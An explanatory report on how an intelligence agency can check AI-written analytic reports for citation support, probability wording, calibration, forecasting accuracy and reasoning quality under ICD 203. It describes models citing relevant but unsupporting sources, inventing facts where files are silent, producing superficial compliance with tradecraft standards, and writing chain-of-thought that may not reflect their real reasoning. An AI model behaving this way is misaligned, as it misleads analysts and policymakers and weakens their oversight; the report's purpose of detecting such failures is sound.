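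AI citations often lead to relevant pages that don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. Software paired each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore think the report is much better supported than it is.

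Those figures may make the citations look somewhat worse than they were. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. The judging model also had to fail any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, a small check for an experiment of that size.

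Onweller and colleagues found that two models cited sources less accurately when allowed more searches and page visits. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance hardly changed. The test covered only two models, but the result is a concern for intelligence work because ICD 203 calls for analysis based on all available sources, and a system that reads more of them may cite them less accurately. An earlier comparison, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), also found that the agent with the most supported citations per report, about 111, was clearly less accurate per citation than a rival.

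Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter measure called citation recall, which is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. A claim with no citation counts as a failure. They tested three leading open-source report writers on 20 research tasks. Recall was 59% for AI-Q, made by the chipmaker Nvidia, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit was competitive with MS-Agent on a separate score for general report quality, so a reader could not have told from the writing which report had the worse citations.

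Their tracing also showed where the errors arose. Models that condensed one document at a time were the most accurate, and in AI-Q only 4% of the extracts had lost important context. The AI-Q researcher's notes combined several documents, and 71% of the sampled sentences in them contained a mistake. Replacing those notes with the extracts raised AI-Q's citation recall from about 65% to 70% on a larger set of 50 tasks, and its citation precision, the share of its citations that are good, from 88% to 94%. The improvement in recall is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about four points, but the change was simple and did not noticeably reduce the quality of the reports.

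Tracing of this kind depends on a complete log of what each model received and wrote. That requirement somewhat clarifies a vague clause in ICD 505, in which ODNI requires agencies to maintain data traceability between an AI's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Hirsch and colleagues did this tracing for three systems that other people had built, and their method agreed with human annotators about where a sentence came from in 75% of the relevant cases. An agency that designs its own system would have difficulty arguing that keeping such a log is impracticable.

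### From news articles to classified files

Onweller and colleagues left out systems that search private document collections, so their figures do not transfer directly to the CIA. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer analogue, in which systems wrote English reports from a fixed collection of about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request described the reader's background and needs. Human assessors compared the reports' sentences with the cited articles. A sentence passed only if each article it cited supported all of it, so a sentence that took half its content from each of two articles failed.

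In the best run on short reports, 64% of sentences passed. Because of an administrative error, a language model made about a third of the citation judgments, but it seems to have been strict, so human assessors might have given a somewhat higher figure. The human scores do not yet support Lawrie and colleagues' conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The scores from their automatic judge, which passed 93% of the sentences in the same run, fit that conclusion much better.

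The assessors also listed the facts that a good report should contain, and no run covered more than about 23% of them with proper support. Some omissions were unavoidable because the reports were short. But checking every endnote will not show a reader which relevant cables the search step missed.

Citation errors should be rarer in classified work because every report in an official database has an identifier, so software can immediately reject an invented source. This check is necessary even with a closed collection. One RAGTIME team's reports cited three different documents on average, of which only 1.85 were in the collection. Stronger models released since these tests probably cite more accurately.

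Other features of intelligence work make accurate sourcing harder. News articles usually name their sources, while a spy's report gives only a guarded description, and a careless paraphrase can make the source sound more credible than he is. Compartments, which restrict the most sensitive files to a short list of people, may leave the system with only a summary of the original report. The public tests also do not score judgments. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), which set out the framework behind RAGTIME, does not cover information that the documents do not explicitly support, such as the judgment that "a spring test is unlikely." The published rates are therefore a rough guide to how a system handles facts, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it cites the right sources for a conclusion.

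Applying any single figure to the April report would be unwise, but the general pattern carries over. Invented sources are easy to eliminate, while relevant sources that do not support the claim are common and look fine at a glance. The CIA could measure its own error rate by having analysts score a few hundred citations from its system.

### Spot checks

Suppose that an AI-written report has 40 citations and that two of them are wrong. This would be a good report by the standards of those tests, with 95% of its citations sound. A reviewer picks ten at random and compares each with its source. The chance that all ten are fine is

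(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 0.56,

because both wrong citations have to fall among the 30 that the reviewer did not pick. So the check finds at least one error only 44% of the time. For a 90% chance the reviewer has to read 27.

| Citations checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 90% | 45% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

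The table optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every error on sight. Even after 27 checks, the reviewer will more often than not leave at least one error in the report, so they may as well do the remaining 13.

Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that pace, a spot check of ten citations takes an hour and 40 minutes, and checking all 40 takes nearly seven hours. The system may have drafted the report in minutes, so managers will be tempted to settle for the spot check.

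Spot checks are good at catching reports with many wrong citations. If nine of the 40 citations are wrong, which is about the error rate of the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong citation 95% of the time. One bad citation in a small sample is reason enough to check the rest. But a clean sample is only weak evidence that the rest are correct, since a report with nine wrong citations would still pass 5% of the time.

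Spot checks are also useful for judging a system over time. Checking ten random citations in each of 30 reports gives reviewers 300 results, enough to distinguish a system with 5% bad citations from one with 15%. The agency can use the estimated error rate to help decide whether to keep using the system, but the rate does not show that any particular report is sound.

For a single report, it makes more sense to check the most important citations first. If eight of the 40 citations support the key judgments, a reviewer can read those eight in about an hour and 20 minutes and know whether they are sound. A random sample of the rest then gives some idea of their general quality. The reviewer should not let the AI pick the sample.

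### When software can check everything

Ordinary software can fully handle part of the source checking without a language model. It can confirm that each identifier leads to a document, that the cited date and title match it, that quotations are exact, and that every endnote has the required elements. It can also compare each source descriptor with the one in the original and flag any difference, which would catch many caveats the report has dropped. There is no good reason to run these checks on only a sample.

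Rao and colleagues demonstrated the idea with web addresses. They gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let the models correct their own citations. The share of dead addresses fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or charged for access. Checking citations against an agency's own database should leave far fewer unresolved.

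Judging whether a document supports a sentence takes interpretation, so a language model or a person has to do it. Some models do it poorly. In the RAGTIME run, the automatic judge passed 93% of sentences, while the mostly human assessment passed 64%. The judge could have caught at most about a fifth of the unsupported sentences, so an agency that relied on it would approve most of them.

A better judge could save a lot of work. GPT-5 Mini, the model that filled in the missing RAGTIME judgments, had precision and recall of about 81% when Lawrie and colleagues compared it with human assessors on 1,000 balanced pairs of sentences and documents. If it catches 81% of bad citations and wrongly flags 19% of good ones, it would flag about nine citations in the report with 40, and seven of those would be good. By reading those nine, a person would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the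 two errors and a 66% chance of finding both, with slightly less reading than the random sample of ten requires. This assumes that the model's chances of catching each error are independent. If both errors are subtle in the same way, it may well miss both.

A model can reasonably screen every citation if the agency has measured how many errors the model misses on the agency's own kind of documents, and if people read every citation it flags and a few that it passes. It should be a different model from the one that wrote the report, because models tend to rate their own output too favourably. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked report-writing systems in nearly the same order as human assessors. The agency would still need to measure how many errors such a judge misses, because a judge can rank systems correctly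 and still miss many individual errors, as long as it misses them at similar rates for every system.

Software can look for signs that reports share an origin or that a document was planted. It can group reports that repeat the same details or lead back to the same identifier, and it can flag a claim that appeared on many websites on the same day. Confirming either suspicion usually takes information that is not in the documents, such as who the source is and how he learned what he reported. For the missile test, the reviewer would have to call the office that runs the source in the defence ministry.

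## Checking how the report states uncertainty

A report's main judgment may be too strong even if every endnote is sound. In the missile test example, the model has to make its own estimate of the chance of a test and then choose a word to express that estimate. A reader needs to know what the word means and how often the system has been right when it used that word before.

### The permitted words

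When an analytic product states how likely something is, ODNI's ICD 203 requires it to use terms from one of two fixed sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
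| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should preferably keep to one set of probability terms, and a report that mixes sets needs a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring probability ranges share an endpoint, so a chance of exactly 20% could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The table doesn't include "possible", "may" or "could". If a report calls a test in the spring "possible", nobody can show that the report was wrong, whether or not the test happens. Software can easily search a draft for such words.

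The bands differ somewhat from everyday usage. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the median reading of "likely" was 70%, well inside its band. But the median for "unlikely" was 20%, at the bottom of its band, and for "improbable" it was 10%, well below it. An official who has never seen the table may therefore take "improbable" to mean 10% when the writer meant 40%. Readers also disagree with each other. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes a study, classified until 2007, in which even a small group of professional airmen interpreted probability words very differently.

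Language models use these words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions, ten times per model, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the others. The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. It may be wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, though the evidence is weak. A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's text will probably think of a slightly lower chance than the model would assign to it.

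Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, while GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, missed by about 27 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the test presented the words without context. Earlier research that Petridis and colleagues cite found that models attach a higher number to the same word when they treat the statement around it as true.

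An agency can avoid most of these problems by having the model produce a number, having ordinary software pick the matching word from the table, and printing both. ICD 203 requires the word but does not forbid the number. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources as early as 1976, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), but it later dropped the trial.

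### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how strong the evidence and logic behind that judgment are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a country's missile program might also put the chance of a missile test at 50%, but with low confidence, because the first good report could change the figure completely.

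Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A product that uses a label such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that a spring test is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only the first half. An acceptable version needs two sentences:

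"A missile test before 1 June is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the satellite photographs are recent, but our only human source heard the minister's remark second-hand."

This version also explains where the uncertainty comes from, which the directive requires for major judgments. Where appropriate, the report should also list signs that would change the judgment, such as fuel trucks arriving at the launch site.

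The rule began with complaints from senior readers. The National Intelligence University recounts that in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy to the DNI, told the drafters of the most senior products to separate the two statements. ICD 203 extended the rule to all analytic products in 2015, but confusion persisted, partly because the directive does not define the confidence levels. Most agencies use high, moderate and low, but they have disagreed about the criteria for each.

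The two measures also overlap, since weak evidence should affect both. The university's paper gives the made-up example of a judgment, held with low confidence, that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and calls it nonsensical. Reviewers can look for the same mistake in an AI-written report. An extreme probability needs strong evidence, so if "almost certain" appears next to "low confidence", at least one of the labels is wrong.

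### Whose confidence?

ICD 203 refers to "the analyst's confidence". If a model wrote the report without an analyst, it is unclear whose confidence the label describes.

One view is that it hardly matters whether an AI drafter feels confident, because a confidence level describes the evidence. Anyone can check how many sources there are, how direct their access is and whether they agree. Cardillo described confidence mainly as trust in the sources, and agencies' definitions put sourcing first. A finished CIA paper also states the agency's view, so the drafter's feelings are irrelevant. A program that applied clear criteria to the evidence could assign levels at least as consistently as a group of analysts.

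The opposing answer starts from the directive's third item, understanding of the topic. An experienced analyst may remember that this ministry has cleared a launch site before to fool satellites, even though nothing in the file mentions it. A reader can also ask the analyst what would raise "moderate" to "high", and the analyst can answer from the reasons for the original choice. A model, by contrast, may write "moderate confidence" only because the phrase is common in such reports. The National Intelligence University notes that human analysts already seem to default to "moderate" in most products, and a model trained on those products could easily do the same.

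The second answer is stronger for now because the first depends on clear criteria, which ICD 203 lacks. The CIA could write its own criteria and test whether a model applies them as experienced analysts do. Until then, an analyst who has read the main sources should set the confidence level, or the report should omit it. ICD 203 appears to allow the omission, since the same-sentence rule covers only products that use a confidence level. The report would still have to explain how good its evidence is.

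### Where the number comes from

Likelihood is easier to test than confidence, because reviewers can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. But engineers can get a probability from a language model in several ways, which can give different results.

The most direct check is to read the model's word probabilities. An engineer gives the model the file, asks whether a test will take place before 1 June, and looks at the probabilities for the next word. If "yes" has 0.12, "no" has 0.48 and other words share the rest, then "yes" has 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 20% of the probability given to the two answers. This figure measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no" to that particular prompt, so it can shift if the engineer rephrases the question. It is also little use after the model has written three paragraphs arguing that no test is coming, because "no" is then the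 obvious next word. The method does not work for whole sentences, because a model can express the same judgment in many ways and divides the probability among them.

The engineer can also ask the model for a percentage. That number is more generated text, so it may not match the word probabilities. Petridis and colleagues review research that found stated confidence less reliable than word probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In one study, the models' stated scores were almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answers were correct. Still, a stated number can reflect a long search and a chain of reasoning, and forecasting tests usually score stated numbers. Training can improve them. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained on the real outcomes of its forecasts gave better calibrated probabilities than prompting or repeated sampling did, and it also beat a model about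 seven times its size without that training.

The remaining option is to run the system many times and count the answers. If 16 of 20 runs conclude that there will be no test, the agreement is 80%. This measures how stable the model's answer is, and it is a good way to catch details that the model invents anew in each run. But all 20 runs read the same file, so one planted document or one persuasive fabricator like Curveball could mislead all of them. The figure is also imprecise, because 16 out of 20 is consistent with an underlying rate from about 56% to 94%.

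A reader who sees "unlikely" in an AI-written report should be able to find out which of these methods produced it, or whether the model wrote the word without using any of them. The agency has no reason to treat a result from any method as the real chance of an event until it has compared many such results with what happened.

### The Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events that they give a 70% chance do happen, and likewise for other percentages. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

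Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better.

Suppose that a system makes ten judgments at 90%, which is "very likely" in ICD 203's terms, and seven of them come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.

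Always saying 50% also scores 0.25, so the system's forecasts were no better than a shrug. If it had said 70% each time, it would have scored

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

With the same evidence and events, the system would have done better just by writing "likely" instead of "very likely".

When a forecaster gives every event the same probability p, and a share q of the events happen, the score equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). In the example this is 0.04 + 0.21. The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, and saying 70% removes it. To reduce the second part, the forecaster has to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. A system that gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that didn't would score 0.01. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that labels every event "likely" can still be perfectly calibrated. ICD 203 tells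 analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they really believe, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen their expected score.

### How well language models forecast

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2024 the best language model without access to crowd forecasts scored 0.136 on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters on which lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several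 AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

How much this proves is disputed. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far skew towards short time horizons, whereas an intelligence estimate may look years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports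 that by May 2026, AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecast but were still far behind the professionals.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. A system can therefore get a good score by staying close to a price that other people set. This is a more serious objection for secret work, because many of the questions an intelligence agency studies have no such price.

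In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents built on eight recent models without showing them market prices. The test had 287 yes-or-no questions in nine fields, including geopolitics. Every question was set as of 1 July 2026, and the agents could search only material published before that date. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17. This score can't be compared with the much better ForecastBench scores above because the questions were different. Comparisons within the study are more informative. The best agent's error was about 31% lower than the error from always answering 50%, and on 54 questions that also had a market price, the leading agents did about as well as the market.

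Calibration varied more between the models than accuracy. Wang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bands and compared the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate overall. An 11-point error can easily put a judgment in the wrong ICD 203 band. An agency that chose a model by accuracy alone could miss this difference.

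Searching for information improved the agents' forecasts in most fields, but in geopolitics it helped little or made them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the available coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. In a case they traced from another field, several models gave a specific but unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement. Intelligence files contain many specific, unofficial reports, so the CIA should test for this error. The two GPT-6 models also declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones.

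*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) supports a more modest use of language models, as a supplement to outside forecasts rather than a replacement. On 4,974 questions, the best language model alone scored 0.095 (lower is better), while an existing outside forecast, recalibrated on earlier results, scored 0.076. Combining the two, with more weight on the model where it had proved competent, improved the score slightly to 0.073.

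### How well analysts forecast

A model's errors matter less if analysts make the same ones. The best-known evidence on working analysts is from Canada. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The analysts, especially the senior ones, were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, and when they erred, they mostly gave less extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified.

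This is a demanding baseline, perhaps partly because analysts have to answer for their forecasts. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that predictions in MIT's *Technology Review* were much less accurate than strategic intelligence forecasts, and suggests a lack of accountability as one possible reason. An AI system has no reputation to protect, so the agency itself would have to track the accuracy of the system's forecasts.

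The Canadian results may not apply to the CIA. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the best Brier score won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. One of those groups, the Good Judgment Project, used volunteers from around the world, so its results are evidence of what amateurs can do with good methods but little evidence about finished CIA reports. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the intelligence community adopted its tradecraft norms without properly testing them, and that some may make analysis worse.

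The Canadian analysts' scores are not directly comparable with those of the AI systems, because the questions were different. The CIA could make a fair comparison by giving its analysts and a model the same file and questions, and recording both sets of probabilities before the events.

### Guessing when the file has no answer

A report can also fail to mention uncertainty. If the source file does not give a missile's range, a good report notes that the figure is missing. A model may instead write "the missile has a range of 1,200 kilometres", without even a "likely". A model can make this error even if all its forecasts are accurate, so checking the forecasts would not reveal it.

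*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures something close to it. The test asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, while a rate of 4% means it gives one or two.

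The leading models differ by about that much. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second in the firm's test of how many facts a model gets right, so a model can know a lot and still guess often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a drop in the rate for OpenAI's models from 92% to 51% with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% may mean little, because the firm removed easy questions from the test in October.

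The benchmark tests what a model recalls, whereas a CIA system would presumably work from documents. Working from documents should reduce guessing but will not end it, because files also have gaps. An agency can test its own system by removing the only document that contains an answer and checking whether the system reports that the answer is missing or makes one up.

### How many judgments are enough

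Ten judgments made with 90% confidence are too few to show whether a system is overconfident. Even if the system is right 90% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that three or more of the ten will be wrong. Thirty judgments are enough to detect gross overconfidence. The chance that seven or more of the 30 will be wrong is less than 3% if the system is right 90% of the time, but 84% if it is right only 70% of the time.

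To trust the choice of words, an agency needs to know that events called "likely" happen between 55% and 80% of the time. A rough estimate of the number of judgments required is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²,

where p is the middle of the band and m is half its width. With that many judgments, the 95% margin of error just fits inside the band, provided the true rate is in the middle.

| Term | Resolved judgments needed |
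|---|---|
| almost no chance | 280 |
| very unlikely | 75 |
| unlikely | 54 |
| roughly even chance | 385 |
| likely | 54 |
| very likely | 75 |
| almost certain | 280 |

Checking the whole vocabulary takes about 1,200 resolved judgments, close to the number Mandel and Barnes scored. An agency could reduce this to about 800 by treating "a test is unlikely" as "it is likely that there will be no test" and pooling the matching bands. But this assumes that the model handles negative words as well as positive ones, which Petridis and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt.

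Errors in estimates tend to be hard to detect with small samples. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated success rates on cybersecurity tasks. Chance could explain every model's errors when each observed rate was based on 40 tasks, but errors of only 2.1 to 4.5 points were clearly visible when it was based on 1,507.

The 1,200 figure is also a minimum because it assumes the judgments are independent. Twenty judgments about the same crisis may all fail for the same reason and count for little more than one. The agency also needs separate records for different subjects, since a system that is well calibrated on central bank decisions may be badly calibrated on missile tests. Each judgment must also be specific enough for someone to tell whether it came true. If a missile explodes on the launch pad in the first week of June, "a spring test is unlikely" is hard to score because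 it doesn't specify when spring ends or whether a failed launch counts as a test. ICD 203 calls for clarity about the timing and nature of an outcome largely for this reason.

A system that made 20 scorable judgments a week would need 60 weeks to reach 1,200, plus time for the last events to resolve. By then the agency would probably be using a different model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

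The practical solution is to test models on past events, as Wang and colleagues did. The CIA has a large archive of dated reports, so it can show a model only what was on file on a given day, ask for a probability and score the answer immediately. The questions have to concern events after the model's training data ends, because that data may otherwise contain the outcomes. Each new model therefore needs recent questions, and until enough of those have resolved, the agency will know very little about how often events the model calls "unlikely" happen.

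## Checking the report's reasoning and objectivity

A report with real citations and carefully chosen probability words can still be badly argued. Four of the tradecraft standards in ICD 203 deal with reasoning: keeping information apart from assumptions and judgments, weighing alternatives, arguing clearly, and explaining changes. A reviewer can mostly check these from the text and its supporting file. ICD 203 also requires objectivity and independence from political considerations, which are harder to check because a reader can't see on the page what influenced the writer.

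### A paragraph that looks fine

Suppose that in mid-March a model writes this about the missile test (endnotes omitted):

> A missile test before 1 June is unlikely. Satellite photographs confirm that preparations have stopped. The minister is promising a test only to win votes for the defence budget. An alternative explanation is that the ministry is hiding its preparations, but the available evidence does not support this. Our judgment is consistent with previous reporting.

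The file contains photographs from 5 and 12 March, both of an empty launch site. It also has the source's second-hand account that the minister wants a spring test, and a record showing that he has promised five tests since 2022 and held one. In its last assessment, from December, the CIA put the chance of a spring test at roughly even.

The paragraph's first sentence is defensible, but each of the other four has a problem. A hurried reviewer might still pass the paragraph because it opens with its judgment, gives evidence, mentions an alternative and refers to earlier work.

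### Information, assumptions and judgments

In ICD 203, ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. A reviewer can label each sentence as information, assumption or judgment, then look for a source for each sentence labelled information.

The photographs show an empty site. The claim that preparations have "stopped" is a judgment, and a strange one, since nothing in the file suggests that they ever started. The endnote would lead to real photographs of the right place, so a quick citation check could miss the problem. The budget motive has no source. Ministers do talk up weapons when they want money, and a model trained on a lot of writing about ministers can easily produce such a sentence. Here the motive is an assumption, written as a fact and used to dismiss the minister's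 remark.

The directive requires a report to state any assumption that its argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The paragraph omits its most important assumption, which is that crews have to work at this site, in view of satellites, for a long time before a launch. Without that assumption, an empty site in March is hardly evidence about May.

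A model can make a report look compliant by listing "key assumptions" that nobody would dispute, such as that the ministry will still control the missile programme in June. The reviewer can test each listed assumption by asking whether the judgment would change if the assumption were false. They can then find missing assumptions by asking, for each piece of evidence, what else has to be true for it to support the judgment.

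### Alternative hypotheses

Under ICD 203, a report should present plausible alternatives and discuss their likelihood, their assumptions or their implications for US interests. It should also identify signs that would make them more or less likely. The paragraph names one alternative and dismisses it in the same sentence. A model can easily appear to comply this way, by writing "an alternative explanation is" without comparing any explanations.

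Analysts have techniques for making the comparison explicit. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find hypotheses, describes several of them. In a premortem, the analyst assumes that the leading hypothesis is wrong and works backwards to find the mistake. In analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst scores each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with every hypothesis. For the missile test, the result might look like this:

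| Evidence | Test after open preparation | Test after hidden preparation | No test before 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch site empty on 5 and 12 March | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Second-hand report that the minister wants a spring test | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Minister has held one of five promised tests | Somewhat inconsistent | Somewhat inconsistent | Consistent |

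The photographs count against open preparation but don't distinguish hidden preparation from no test. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if the second is true).

The site would look empty either way, so the fraction is about 1. If a reviewer put the odds of a hidden test against no test at 1 to 3 before seeing the photographs, the odds are still 1 to 3 afterwards, which is a 25% chance of a hidden test. That counts as "unlikely", but the statement that the evidence does not support hidden preparation is misleading, because the photographs fit hidden preparation and the preferred explanation equally well.

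A model can fill in a table to suit a conclusion it has already written, so a completed table doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. It is safer to have one run of the system score the evidence before another run writes the conclusion. Mandel and Tetlock have doubts about untested tradecraft norms, so an agency should also measure whether such tables improve a model's judgments.

### Clear argument

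Under ICD 203, a report should put its main message first, support every judgment, be internally consistent and acknowledge significant contrary information. Fluent writing helps a report seem to meet all of these standards. Words such as "confirm" and "therefore" suggest a logical connection, and the reader may not check whether there is one. A crude test that often works is to delete these words and ask whether the next sentence still follows.

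The contrary information in the example is the source's account that the minister wants a test. The paragraph presents this as a public promise made for votes. What a minister says he wants inside his own ministry is usually better evidence of his intentions than a speech to parliament, so the change of wording removes most of the case against the judgment. A reviewer would notice this only by starting from the file and checking how the paragraph treats the document that most contradicts the judgment.

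Longer reports need a check for consistency across sections. Some systems divide the work among several models, so the analysis on page two might be based on a launch taking three months to prepare and the analysis on page five on it taking two weeks, even though both pages read well.

### Changes from earlier analysis

ICD 203 says that a report explaining whether a judgment has changed should avoid boilerplate and describe how new information or different reasoning led to the judgment. "Consistent with previous reporting" is boilerplate, and here it is also false, because in December the CIA put the chance at roughly even. The reviewer can see this just by opening the December assessment.

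An AI-written judgment can also change because the model changed, a cause the directive does not mention. Suppose the agency switched to a newer model in January. The judgment may have fallen from "roughly even chance" to "unlikely" because the site is still empty, or because the new model gives lower probabilities on the same evidence. The agency can check by running the new model several times on the December file. If the result is mostly "unlikely", the photographs did not cause the change, and a policymaker who reads the new report as news about the missile programme will be misled.

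### The corrected paragraph

> A missile test before 1 June is unlikely. Photographs from 5 and 12 March show an empty launch site. A defence ministry source reports second-hand that the minister wants a spring test, but the minister has promised five tests since 2022 and held one. We assume that crews need about three months of visible work at this site, as they did before that test. If they can prepare under cover or launch from elsewhere, the photographs are of little use and the chance of a test is roughly even. New equipment at the site would raise our estimate. We have lowered our estimate from roughly even in December because visible work would probably have begun by now.

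This version gives the same judgment but is about twice as long and reads less smoothly. If there is room for only one of the additions, it should be the assumption about preparation time, because the judgment depends on it most.

The AI co-workers that Ellis described would compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, so they would have to tell these two paragraphs apart. An agency might train them on grades that human evaluators gave to past reports. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the scale that ODNI's evaluators use is reliable or valid. If evaluators reward a report for merely mentioning an alternative, a model trained on their grades will probably do the same.

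### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Under ICD 203, analysts must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. A manager can ask an analyst why she discounted a minister's remark, and may learn something from her answer. A language model's closest equivalent to that answer is its chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before answering. Reviewers could search it for hidden assumptions if it reliably showed what produced the judgment.

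*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a precise account of what "reliably" would mean. In faithful reasoning, information in the prompt affects the answer by way of the written working. In unfaithful reasoning, it can affect the answer directly, without appearing in the working at all. Faithfulness has three parts:

- sufficiency, meaning that the working determines the answer;
- completeness, meaning that the working includes everything in the prompt that bears on the answer;
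- necessity, meaning that the model really uses the working and does not add it as a justification afterwards.

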